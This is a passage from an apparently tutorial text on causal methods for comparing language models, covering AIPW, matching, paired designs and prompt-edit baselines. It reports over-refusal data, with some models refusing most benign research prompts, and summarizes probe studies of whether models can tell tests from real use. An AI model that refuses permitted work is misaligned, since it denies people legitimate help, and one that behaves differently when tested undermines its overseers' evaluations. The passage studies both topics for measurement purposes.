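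In the first invented log, B received 800 long prompts and A received 200. If the analyst uses each prompt in only one pair, there are 200 short pairs and 200 long ones. On average, the harm rates in those pairs are 17.5% for A and 14% for B, but 1,200 of the 2,000 prompts go unused. If the analyst can reuse A's prompts, every one of B's prompts has a match. The rates are then 25% for A and 20% for B, because the pairs have the same mix of lengths as B's prompts.

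Both results are correct for their own populations. A caliper makes the population harder to describe, because it includes only the prompts that had a close enough match.

A simpler alternative is to sort prompts into bands by propensity score and compare the models within each band. As with bands of length, some confounding can remain inside a band. Matching lets a reader look at the pairs and judge whether they are comparable, which is much harder with a column of weights.

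### Large weights

Weighting makes some prompts count for much more than others, so the estimate is less precise than the number of prompts suggests. The *effective sample size* measures the loss:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is each prompt's weight. In the first log, A has 800 prompts with a weight of 1.25 and 200 with a weight of 5. Its ESS is 2,000² / 6,250 = 640, so its 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. B's ESS is also 640.

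In the second log, A's 550 prompts have an effective sample size (ESS) of only 182. Each of its 50 long prompts has a weight of 20, so changing the answer to one of them from harmless to harmful would raise A's estimated rate of harmful answers by one percentage point.

*Trimming* removes prompts with extreme scores. A common rule keeps only prompts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which would drop every long prompt from the second log. B would then be 4 points safer than A instead of 3 points less safe. Trimming is reasonable if the analyst says that the result now applies only to short prompts.

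*Clipping* keeps the prompts but limits their scores. If the analyst replaces 0.95 with 0.9 and divides by the sum of the weights, A's ESS rises to 321, but A's estimated rate falls from 15% to 13.3%. The estimate is steadier but less accurate.

The final interval should also reflect the uncertainty in the propensity scores. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* refits the propensity model in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples, so its intervals account for sampling error in the scores but not for any error from confounding.

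### Combining the two models

Augmented inverse-probability weighting, or AIPW, begins with the outcome model's predictions and uses weighting to correct them. For model B, the estimate is the average over all prompts of

g_B(X) + [T = B] × (Y − g_B(X)) / e(X)

Here g_B(X) is the predicted harm rate for B on a prompt with features X, and [T = B] is 1 if B answered the prompt and 0 otherwise. The formula for A replaces e with 1 − e.

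An outcome model that ignores length illustrates how AIPW's correction works. The model predicts the raw rates, 10% for every prompt sent to A and 20% for every prompt sent to B.

| | A, short | A, long | B, short | B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 40 | 60 | 8 | 192 |
| Predicted | 80 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Difference | −40 | +40 | −32 | +32 |
| Weight | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Weighted difference | −50 | +200 | −160 | +40 |

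A's weighted differences add up to +150. Dividing by 2,000 prompts gives a correction of +7.5 points, which raises A's estimate from 10% to 17.5%. B's add up to −120, a correction of −6 points, which lowers its estimate from 20% to 14%. The correct propensity scores fixed both estimates even though the outcome model was badly wrong.

The protection also holds when only the outcome model is right. Suppose the propensity model wrongly gives every prompt a score of 0.5. The outcome model's predictions match the harmful answers in all four columns, so every difference is zero and the weights have no effect. The estimates are again 17.5% and 14%. Weighting alone with those scores would give the raw 10% and 20%.

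This property is why statisticians call the method *doubly robust*. A short calculation shows where it comes from. If μ_B(X) is B's true harm rate, e(X) the true score and ê(X) the estimated one, the average error in B's estimate is

E[(e/ê − 1) × (μ_B − g_B)]

The first factor is zero if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. If both models are slightly wrong, the error in the estimate is roughly the product of their errors. For example, outcome predictions that are 2 points too low and propensity scores that are 10% too low produce an error of only about 0.2 points.

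The two models' errors also multiply when they are large. If the outcome model still ignores length and the propensity model exaggerates its role, giving short prompts a score of 0.05 and long ones 0.95, AIPW puts A's harm rate at 47.9% and B's at −10.3%. A negative rate is impossible, and the raw comparison, though misleading, did not produce one. Double robustness also doesn't protect against a confounder missing from X, because both models are then normally wrong in a way that biases the estimate.

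Hlynsson's simulation is weak evidence about which method to prefer. The true effect was 5, and over 1,000 runs the doubly robust method averaged 5.00, inverse weighting 3.23, outcome modelling 5.95 and matching 5.75. But the simulated treatments followed a logistic model and the outcomes a linear one, and the analysis fitted those same models. Weighting and outcome modelling should therefore both have come close to 5, so their errors probably reflect how the methods were implemented.

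In a second simulation by Hlynsson, patients received a drug twice. The first dose affected the result of a blood test, which then influenced the second dose. The drug had no effect on the final outcome, but stratifying by the blood test gave effects of −0.088 and +0.115, while the doubly robust estimate was −0.002. In a long conversation, a user's second message is in a similar position to the blood test if the first reply shapes the message and the message then affects which model the user turns to next.

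### Cross-fitting

Flexible machine-learning models can capture complicated effects of length and topic, but they can also memorise the data. If an outcome model exactly reproduces all of A's recorded results, the correction for A is zero, even if the model predicts poorly for the prompts that went to B. AIPW then no longer protects against errors in the outcome model, and there is no visible sign of the problem.

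Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the log into, say, five parts, fits the outcome and propensity models on four of them, and uses the models to predict the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every prompt predictions from models fitted without its result. In a usage log, all of one user's conversations should go into the same part. Otherwise, the models will be fitted partly to the habits of users whose conversations they predict.

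Combining cross-fitting with an estimator such as AIPW is called *double machine learning*. Frauen and colleagues recommend it for ranking language models because it can give valid confidence intervals even when the adjustment uses black-box models. This guarantee holds for large samples and requires both models to be reasonably accurate. It also requires overlap, which machine learning cannot create.

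### Galeras: adjustment without confounding

Galeras, the code-generation benchmark that Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues published in 2023, is one of the few language-model evaluations to try several of these estimators on the same data. It compared two methods of prompting ChatGPT with a plain instruction, and named prompt size, white space, lines of code and the number of tokens as confounders. These are the published effects on similarity to the original code, in points out of 100:

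| Estimate | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −5 | +3 |
| Stratification | −5.1 | +3.3 |
| Inverse weighting | −5.1 | +3.3 |
| Matching | −3.7 | +6.9 |

Stratification and weighting return the raw differences, as expected when every function appears with every prompt style. In a comparison of two styles, each function then has a propensity score of one half, so all the weights are equal and there is no imbalance to correct.

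The researchers chose the confounders because they correlated strongly with the outcome, not because they influenced which prompts a function received. Prompt size is a mediator here, and adjusting properly for it would have made the comparison impossible. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, a follow-up by Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), gives the lengths of a similar set of prompts. The average, shortest and longest prompts in one style were each exactly 14 words longer than in the control style. The function and prompt length together would therefore identify the style, so every propensity score would be 0 or 1. Weighting reproduced the raw differences in the 2023 study, so prompt size probably had little influence on the propensity scores used there.

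The matching estimates also failed the study's own *refutation tests*, which rerun an analysis after a change that should have a predictable result. A placebo test shuffles the treatment labels, so the effect should fall to about zero. For the first prompting method, matching gave a placebo effect of 298 points on a scale that runs to 100, which suggests an error in the code or the table. Another test adds a column of random numbers as an extra confounder, which should not change the estimates. The matching estimates moved from −3.7 to −5.2 and from +6.9 to +3.3, which brought them close to the other methods' estimates.

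Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the matching results were unstable. Stratification and weighting passed both tests, which involved shuffling labels and adding noise. This is only modest reassurance, because such tests can detect a faulty calculation but not a supposed confounder that is really a consequence of the treatment.

The 2026 follow-up used GPT-3 and about 2,900 functions. It had one result for each function and style, or roughly three times as many results as functions. It measured distance from the original code, so lower is better. The raw differences from the control were +0.0090 and −0.0083, and stratification and weighting gave the same figures to four decimal places, both statistically significant. Matching gave +0.0042 and −0.0098, neither significant. When the researchers added a random column, the matching estimates again moved to nearly the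 raw differences.

Even so, the paper concludes that the causal analysis found no significant effect and that confounders drove the apparent benefit of longer prompts. Its own results show tiny effects but don't support either claim. The only estimates that lost significance came from the method that had failed the random-column test, and the others showed no sign of confounding.

The paper also used prompt length as an *instrument*, a variable that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. The estimated effect was +0.14 for both styles, about three times the control group's average distance. For one style, this was in the opposite direction to the raw difference. Prompt length can't be a valid instrument here because prompt style determines length, not the reverse.

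### Text as a covariate

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It captures more of a prompt's content than length, format and topic do. The cosine similarity between two lists is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. An analyst can match prompts on this similarity or include the numbers in the propensity and outcome models.

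Kireyev did both in the study of refusals and user behaviour. Each conversation had 1,025 covariates, of which 1,024 came from an embedding of the user's first message and one was a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The design relies on the randomness in a model's replies. For example, the log of Vicuna-13b, an older open model, contains the same request for a violent gangster speech twice. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued.

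The text matters because matching on the risk score alone can pair unrelated prompts. It paired a request for Python code "to destroy world" with an exam question about the facial nerve, because the moderation tool gave both a score of about 0.012. For Vicuna-33b, another older model, the estimated effect of a refusal was −32.8 points when matching on the score alone and −12.8 when matching on both text and score.

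Kireyev notes that an embedding may miss features of style, or the marks of a jailbreak attempt, that affect both the model and the user. Since embeddings mainly represent meaning, an analyst should probably add length and format as separate covariates. However, a more detailed description of the prompts makes overlap harder to achieve, because the better the covariates predict which treatment a prompt received, the fewer prompts could have received either treatment.

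### What refusals do to users

Kireyev analysed 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log, called cells, which together contain 354,127 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The analysis compares refusals with answers in the model's first reply and covers only messages with a risk score above 0.01, where most refusals happen. It uses AIPW with five-fold cross-fitting and limits propensity scores to between 0.02 and 0.98.

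Thirteen cells had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate, and in seven of them refusals significantly reduced the chance that the user continued. The table gives those effects in percentage points.

| Model and log | AIPW (95% interval) | Trimmed AIPW | Matching on text and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), risky WildChat | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −14.8 | −30.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky WildChat | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −14.4 | −11.9 |
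| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), risky WildChat | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −10.8 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o, general WildChat | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −7.0 | −8.0 |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o, risky WildChat | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −3.8 | −2.1 |

The methods give the same direction of effect in all seven cells, but the size sometimes differs. It differs most for the first GPT-4, where matching found only 330 pairs. Kireyev points out that the effect shrank across the three GPT-4 releases, but the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance.

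In the other six cells the effect was indistinguishable from zero. One of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had an estimate of +8.2 points, with an interval from +6.0 to +10.3 when every conversation was treated as independent. But many users appeared repeatedly, and allowing for this widened the interval to between −5.9 and +22.2. In that cell, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were blank and only made the model try again, so sending another message is a poor sign of satisfaction.

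### Which effect the formula gives

Kireyev aims to estimate the effect of refusal on the conversations that the model refused, known as the *average treatment effect on the treated*. But the paper's methods section gives the standard AIPW formula, averaged over every conversation, which estimates the effect of refusing all risky messages, including the many that the model would normally answer.

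An appendix works through a single conversation with a different formula, the average over all conversations of

[T(Y − m₀) − (1 − T) × e/(1 − e) × (Y − m₀)] / p

T is 1 for a refusal, Y is 1 if the user continues, e is the predicted chance of refusal, m₀ is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, and p is the share of conversations refused. Refused conversations all get equal weight, and answered ones get the weight e/(1 − e), which makes them resemble the refused ones. The formula is correct for the effect on the treated, which here are the refused conversations.

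The difference shows up in the first invented log. With B as the treatment and A's harm rate wrongly predicted as 10%, B's 200 harmful answers are 100 more than predicted, or 10 points per B prompt. A's weighted differences from the prediction total 0.25 × (−40) + 4 × 40 = 150, or 15 points per B prompt. The effect is therefore 10 − 15 = −5 points, the same as standardising to B's own prompts. The methods-section formula would give −3.5 points, the effect over all prompts.

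For the refused conversation in the appendix, m₀ is 0.293, p is 0.1632 and the user left, so its contribution is −0.293/0.1632, or about −1.8. The other formula would give about −0.32. Kireyev reports that rerunning the analysis with the appendix's calculation exactly reproduces the published −13.39 points for that cell. The published results therefore appear to be effects on refused conversations, and the mistake is in the methods section.

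One of the study's checks seems to have the same problem. To count as precise, a cell needed at least 500 refusals, an interval no wider than 12 points, and an effective sample size of at least 100 among inversely weighted refused conversations. Estimating the effect on the treated reweights the answered conversations instead, so their effective sample size is the one to check. Kireyev also applied the 12-point limit before allowing for repeat users, and four of the 13 cells exceed it after that adjustment.

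Overlap between refused and answered conversations was also limited. In most WildChat cells, the propensity model gives a randomly chosen refused conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one about 90% of the time. Most refusals were thus fairly predictable, and the useful evidence comes from the minority of prompts that could plausibly have been either refused or answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky messages, and nearly half of them had a score above 0.9. Trimming moved its estimate from −24.5 to −18.0 points, and its interval was 23 points wide, so Kireyev left it out of the main results.

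### Why this does not rank models

In Kireyev's study, refusal is the treatment and the estimates describe how users reacted to it, so the results don't rank models by safety. Refusal had the largest effect for the first GPT-4, but that model refused only 4% of its risky conversations, while the November 2023 version refused 16%. The estimates don't show whether the refusals were justified or whether the other replies were harmful. An operator who chose the model with the smallest effect might be choosing the one whose users are most determined to get round a refusal.

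An analyst could reuse the embeddings and AIPW with the model as the treatment and a refusal or harmful answer as the outcome. The calculation would be the same, but users and routers usually don't choose a model at random, whereas random sampling can determine whether a model refuses a given prompt.

Weighting can also fail when the models' data come from different dates. WildChat's data for the first GPT-4 run from April to June 2023, and its data for the November version run from November 2023 to March 2024. If users' habits changed between these periods in ways that the text doesn't capture, no weighting scheme can separate that change from the difference between the models, because the periods don't overlap.

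## Removing the problem by design

A tester who can still send prompts to both models can decide in advance how to assign them, instead of reconstructing the assignment afterward. This makes adjustment unnecessary or much simpler.

### Random assignment

Sometimes each prompt can go to only one model, for example when a company tests two models on its live users. If a coin flip picks the model, every prompt has a propensity score of 0.5, regardless of its length, its topic or anything missing from the log. The raw difference between the models is then an unbiased estimate of the effect.

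Even with random assignment, one model can get more of the long prompts by chance. If each model gets about 1,000 prompts and half of all prompts are long, the models' shares of long prompts will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. At the harm rates in the first invented log, that would change the gap between the models' overall harm rates by about half a percentage point. The tester can prevent this by randomising short and long prompts separately, which statisticians call *blocking*.

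A chat service should randomly assign a model to each user rather than to each message, because one model's reply affects what the user writes next. The standard error should then allow for clustering by user.

### Pairing the results

Sending the same prompts to both models removes confounding by the prompt and also makes the comparison more precise. The two models tend to fail on the same prompts, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other. Miller gives the standard error for each kind of comparison:

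unpaired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. The tester can get the same paired result directly from the difference dᵢ on each of the n prompts, where d̄ is the average difference:

paired SE = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

Suppose both models answer the same 500 short and 500 long prompts, with the harm rates from the first invented log. A gives 175 harmful answers and B gives 140. If both give harmful answers to 90 of the same prompts, then only A does so on 85 and only B on 50. The difference dᵢ is −1 on 85 prompts, +1 on 50 and 0 on the other 865. Its average is −3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The correlation r is about 0.5.

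The next table compares this with other ways of spending the same 2,000 replies. The estimate is −3.5 points in every row.

| How the prompts reached the models | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for B − A |
|---|---|---|
| Usage log, adjusted for length | 2.0 | −7.3 to +0.3 |
| Random assignment | 1.6 | −6.7 to −0.3 |
| Random assignment within each length | 1.5 | −6.5 to −0.5 |
| Same 1,000 prompts, paired | 1.2 | −5.8 to −1.2 |

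A tester who shared the prompts but used the unpaired formula would get the interval in the second row and lose much of the benefit of sharing. If the prompts come in families, the paired calculation needs the same correction for clustering as a single score does.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs on tests of maths, coding and other skills. As a rule of thumb, the paired standard error was close to the standard error of one model's score. In the example above, the standard error is 1.16 points for the pair and 1.20 for A alone.

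Wang also found that random variation between a model's replies to the same question usually contributed more to the paired error than the choice of questions did. Averaging several replies per question therefore reduces the error substantially. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can detect a difference as small as about 11 points. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging may help less on safety tests where a model almost always refuses or almost never does, because its replies then vary little.

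Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this variation, even though doing so may take less computation. If a model's chance of refusing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, then at temperature zero it might refuse every prompt whose chance was above one half and answer the rest. The variance between prompts would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra replies could not reduce it. The setting also changes the estimand if people use the model at a higher temperature.

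### Matched prompts

Using the same prompts for every model is enough to compare models, but not to test whether a prompt's topic causes a refusal, because prompts on different topics usually also differ in length and wording. To avoid this, a matched set varies only the feature being studied across versions of one request, much as the padding and multiple-choice experiments varied length and format.

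*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early set of this kind. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe partners made by small edits to the safe questions. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The partners were added mainly to catch models that comply with everything. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and 14% without it.

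Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, applied the idea to biology research. Their benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three. Each bundle poses the same protein-design task for three targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism (dual-use). In May 2026 they ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models, with the same system prompt. Three judge models labelled most of the replies.

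On these identical prompts, overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
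| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The matching also allows a comparison within each model. Subtracting a model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts gives the average effect of changing the target while keeping the task the same. That effect is 79 points for Grok and only 4 for Kimi, so Kimi's very high refusal rate has little to do with risk.

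Weidener and colleagues call Grok the best-calibrated model on this measure. Their judgment assumes that models should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable because those prompts still describe legitimate research. A separate set of 15 prompts contained open requests for harmful results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time. Using them instead of the dual-use prompts in the subtraction increases Gemini's gap from 13 points to 92, the second largest of the 19 models.

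The matching isn't perfect either. The paper reports no significant difference in prompt length between tiers, but with 47 prompts per tier, its test could miss a difference of 25 percentage points in the share of prompts under a given length. The shared task outline probably keeps the lengths closer than that. Wording is a bigger concern. In the one bundle printed in the paper, the benign and dual-use prompts name different software and ask for different binding strengths, and the dual-use prompt labels its target a "select agent", the US legal term for a tightly regulated pathogen or toxin. That label could account for some of the measured effect of risk.

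The analysis also does not make full use of the matched design. The paper calculates the uncertainty in each model's benign-to-dual-use gap as if the two tiers came from separate bundles, although every bundle contains both. A paired calculation across the 47 bundles would account for the matching and avoid counting five runs of one prompt as five separate prompts.

The same issue affects an otherwise good paired comparison of two Claude releases. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 trials where Opus 4.6 had not, and the reverse happened once. The paper applies McNemar's test, which uses only such disagreements. If all 703 matched trials are treated as independent, the estimated rise in refusals is 13 to 19 percentage points. If each prompt is instead counted once, by its majority result, 23 of the 141 prompts switched to refusal and none switched the other way, which gives a rise of 10 to 22 points.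 The increase is clear with either method, and 21 of the 23 prompts that switched were benign.

### One system prompt for everyone

A shared system prompt prevents the system prompt from confounding the comparison, but the results then apply to that system prompt. Weidener and colleagues checked how much this matters by running five models on 36 of the prompts under four alternatives. One had no system prompt, one described the model as a researcher who uses judgement about dual-use risks, one vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher, and one told the model to refuse when in doubt. The table shows refusal rates:

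| Model | None | Careful researcher | Credentialed user | Refuse when in doubt | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |

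The two Anthropic models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 points across system prompts, and the other models' by 26.7 to 86.7. These figures overstate the contrast, because both Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under every system prompt, so their rates could change only on the benign third of the prompts. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7% and was highest when the system prompt described the user as trustworthy.

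Most of the change in the other models' results came from the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Without it, Mistral's and Nova Pro's results didn't change at all, and DeepSeek's range was about 11 points. Adding it moved Nova Pro above Sonnet. Opus stayed at the top under all four alternatives, but the order in the middle of the table changed, contrary to Weidener and colleagues' statement that the ranking of providers holds under all of them.

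### Crossing two features

If every multiple-choice prompt in a benchmark is about chemistry and every free-text prompt is about law, no analysis can separate the effect of format from the effect of topic. A *crossed* (or factorial) design includes every combination of format and topic, so the tester can compare formats within each topic and topics within each format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design to re-examine evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, an ability that might affect how they behave in tests. The evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with everyday chat. These differ in layout as well as purpose, so a probe could succeed by detecting layout alone.

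Devbunova assembled prompts for all four combinations of purpose (test or everyday request) and layout (benchmark or conversational). The two usual combinations were questions from standard benchmarks and the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations. Another model produced the everyday requests in a benchmark layout by rewriting suitable chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in a conversational layout were the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test.

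Length needed separate treatment, because the typical benchmark question had 248 characters and the typical chat message had 113. Devbunova corrected for this by *histogram matching*, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 length bands of about 36 questions each and drawing the same number of chat messages from each band. Both groups ended up with 1,076 prompts and similar length distributions. Histogram matching adjusts for length before the experiment, whereas weighting does so afterwards. It has a similar side effect, because the chosen chat messages are longer than usual.

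The table shows the share of each group that the probes labelled as tests. The second probe trained on all four groups, so layout no longer predicted the right answer.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday messages in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

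The first column is strong evidence that the usual probe detects layout. Reformatting everyday messages raised their figure from 0% to 94.5%, while rewriting them in an academic tone without the layout left it near 0%.

The second column is harder to interpret. The second probe had trained on other rewritten messages from the same source and the first had not, so 7.2% and 94.5% come from tests of unequal difficulty. The second probe may also have learned to recognise the four data sets. It classified every line of dialogue correctly, even though such lines contain little to mark them as tests. Those lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because only the two ordinary groups were matched for length. All these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and format may matter less in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh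 and Chaudhary, 2026) found that formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons that models under 5 billion parameters gave for calling a prompt a test, and about 60% near 12 billion.

Crossing also reveals effects that depend on a combination of factors. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, a 2026 study, crossed conversation format, type of treatment and positive or negative framing. The risky prompts praised an alternative treatment or cast doubt on a proven one. Because the risk depended on both treatment and framing, an experiment that varied one at a time could miss it.

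The main drawback is the number of combinations. Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed their eight families of system prompt with three levels of clarity and wrote three versions of each combination, so that no result depended on a single sentence. With 3,370 test items, that came to about 240,000 replies per model. They cited cost as the reason for testing the strongest models on so few requests. A tester who can't afford every combination can draw combinations at random, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did.

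Requiring every combination can also change which prompts remain. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) splits harmful requests into the instruction ("write a script") and the harmful content, then puts each part into English, Chinese or Spanish independently. On the same requests, Mistral Small 4's refusal rate differed by 13.7 points between prompts with a Spanish instruction and prompts with Spanish content. GPT-5.4-mini's differed by less than 2 points.

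Zhou and colleagues kept a request only if all nine combinations passed their quality checks. Of 300 sampled requests, 190 passed, including none of the 45 about copyright and three of the 20 about chemical and biological harm. The comparison among those 190 is fair, but they no longer represent the original sample. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the two parts of each prompt differ in length, so swapping which one is in Spanish changes how much of the prompt is in Spanish.

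### What else an edit changes

Every experiment that edits prompts has to change the wording to change anything else. When a tester changes a patient's gender, the new words may also affect the model for reasons unrelated to gender. Epidemiologists call such a change a *compound treatment*. It is not well defined, because "change the gender" covers many possible edits that may have different effects. Comparing models on fixed prompts avoids this problem, because every model gets the same wording.

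In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, so the first figure alone would overstate its sensitivity to gender.

The similarity means that most of the 14.9% is not evidence of sensitivity to gender in particular. Gender could still have had an effect, because a rough calculation gives the 0.8-point difference a margin of error of about 3 points.

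Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit to a prompt with a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text. First they calculate what share of the prompt's tokens the targeted edit changed. Then they have a language model paraphrase the original prompt, retrying up to 50 times until the share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. Finally they test whether the targeted edit changed the tested model's output more than the paraphrase did.

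The paraphrase has to change about as much of the prompt as the edit it is compared with, because larger paraphrases change more answers. On one medical question, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a full rewrite would therefore make almost any edit look harmless.

They applied this baseline to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only five of 120 tests were significant, all for exaggerated, colourful language on the smaller of two Llama models. With 100 patient descriptions and a strict correction for multiple tests, the tests could easily have missed real but modest effects. The method does detect large effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of answers, 84 percentage points more than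 paraphrasing did.

For a refusal test, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose a tester changes the religion mentioned in 1,000 harmless prompts, and also paraphrases each prompt by the same amount. These invented results have equal flip rates:

| Edit | Answered, then refused | Refused, then answered | Flip rate | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of religion | 70 | 10 | 8% | +6.0 points |
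| Matched paraphrase | 41 | 39 | 8% | +0.2 points |

Changing the religion raised the refusal rate by almost 6 points more than paraphrasing did, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points, but this effect doesn't show up in the flip rates. Random reactions to wording change refusals in both directions, so they mostly cancel in an average but add up in a flip rate. The tester should therefore compare the changes in refusal rate, using paired standard errors, and treat flip rates as a measure of general instability.

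Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", but it changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

Averaging over prompts can't remove a side effect that always shifts the result in the same direction. If the new religion's name is rarer or longer than the original, that difference alone could raise refusals on every prompt. Using several names or phrasings for each religion, and checking that the result holds across them, gives some protection.

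Paraphrases can also change more than the tester intends. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper, used five supposedly equivalent ways of pushing back on a model's answer. Models abandoned their answers 0.9% of the time with one wording and 25% to 30% of the time with three others. Those three left out a request to reconsider, and many of the responses counted as abandonments were models objecting to the pushback. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused one wording of a request for a recommendation, but refused two others 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. A baseline built from such paraphrases would be far too high and hide real effects of the targeted edit.

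Wording barely affects some other models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested three leading models on ethical dilemmas in medicine. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of decisions, which was not distinguishable from the 3% that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

Repeating the original prompt is a useful first check, but it can't replace the paraphrases. In Yang and colleagues' study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant against the paraphrase baseline. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures this sensitivity to wording for refusals by rewording harmless prompts and counting how often a model switches from answering to refusing.

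### When the tester can't choose the prompts

All of these designs require access to the models. Once a provider retires a model, nobody outside the provider can send it new prompts. If someone kept the retired model's result on each prompt, a tester can still compare it with a newer model by running the newer model on the same prompts with the same settings. Keeping the full replies is better, because the same judge can then label both models' replies.

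Published scores rarely include a result for every prompt. An analyst who has only two averages and their standard errors must use the unpaired formula, which is valid only if both testers drew their prompts from the same population. Publishing the result for each prompt would take developers little effort. They sometimes have good reason to withhold the prompts themselves, as Weidener and colleagues did with their 15 openly harmful ones, but then outsiders can't run a new model on them.

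A company that holds a private log can send its stored prompts to every model, which turns the log into a shared-prompt test. This works for first messages but less well for later ones, which respond to what the original model wrote. Replaying a prompt also can't show whether a real user would have complained, rephrased the request or left. For those outcomes, an analyst without a live experiment has to adjust the comparison using whatever features the log contains.

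## Response length and judge error

A log contains the length of every response as well as the length of every prompt, so an analyst may be tempted to adjust for both. But a prompt has its length before any model sees it, so prompt length can influence which model people choose. The model itself writes the response:

model → response length → preference

In a single exchange, the response can't influence which model received the prompt, so its length can never confound a comparison of models. It is a mediator if it affects the outcome, as it does when voters like detailed answers. If the outcome is a refusal, response length is largely a consequence of it, because refusals are usually short:

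model → refusal → response length

(In a longer conversation, the length of an earlier response is a feature of the next prompt, so it can be a confounder there.)

Adjusting for response length therefore removes part of the difference that the models themselves cause. Leaderboard developers sometimes want exactly that.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval was an influential early benchmark of how well chatbots follow instructions. The same 805 instructions go to the evaluated model and to a baseline, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

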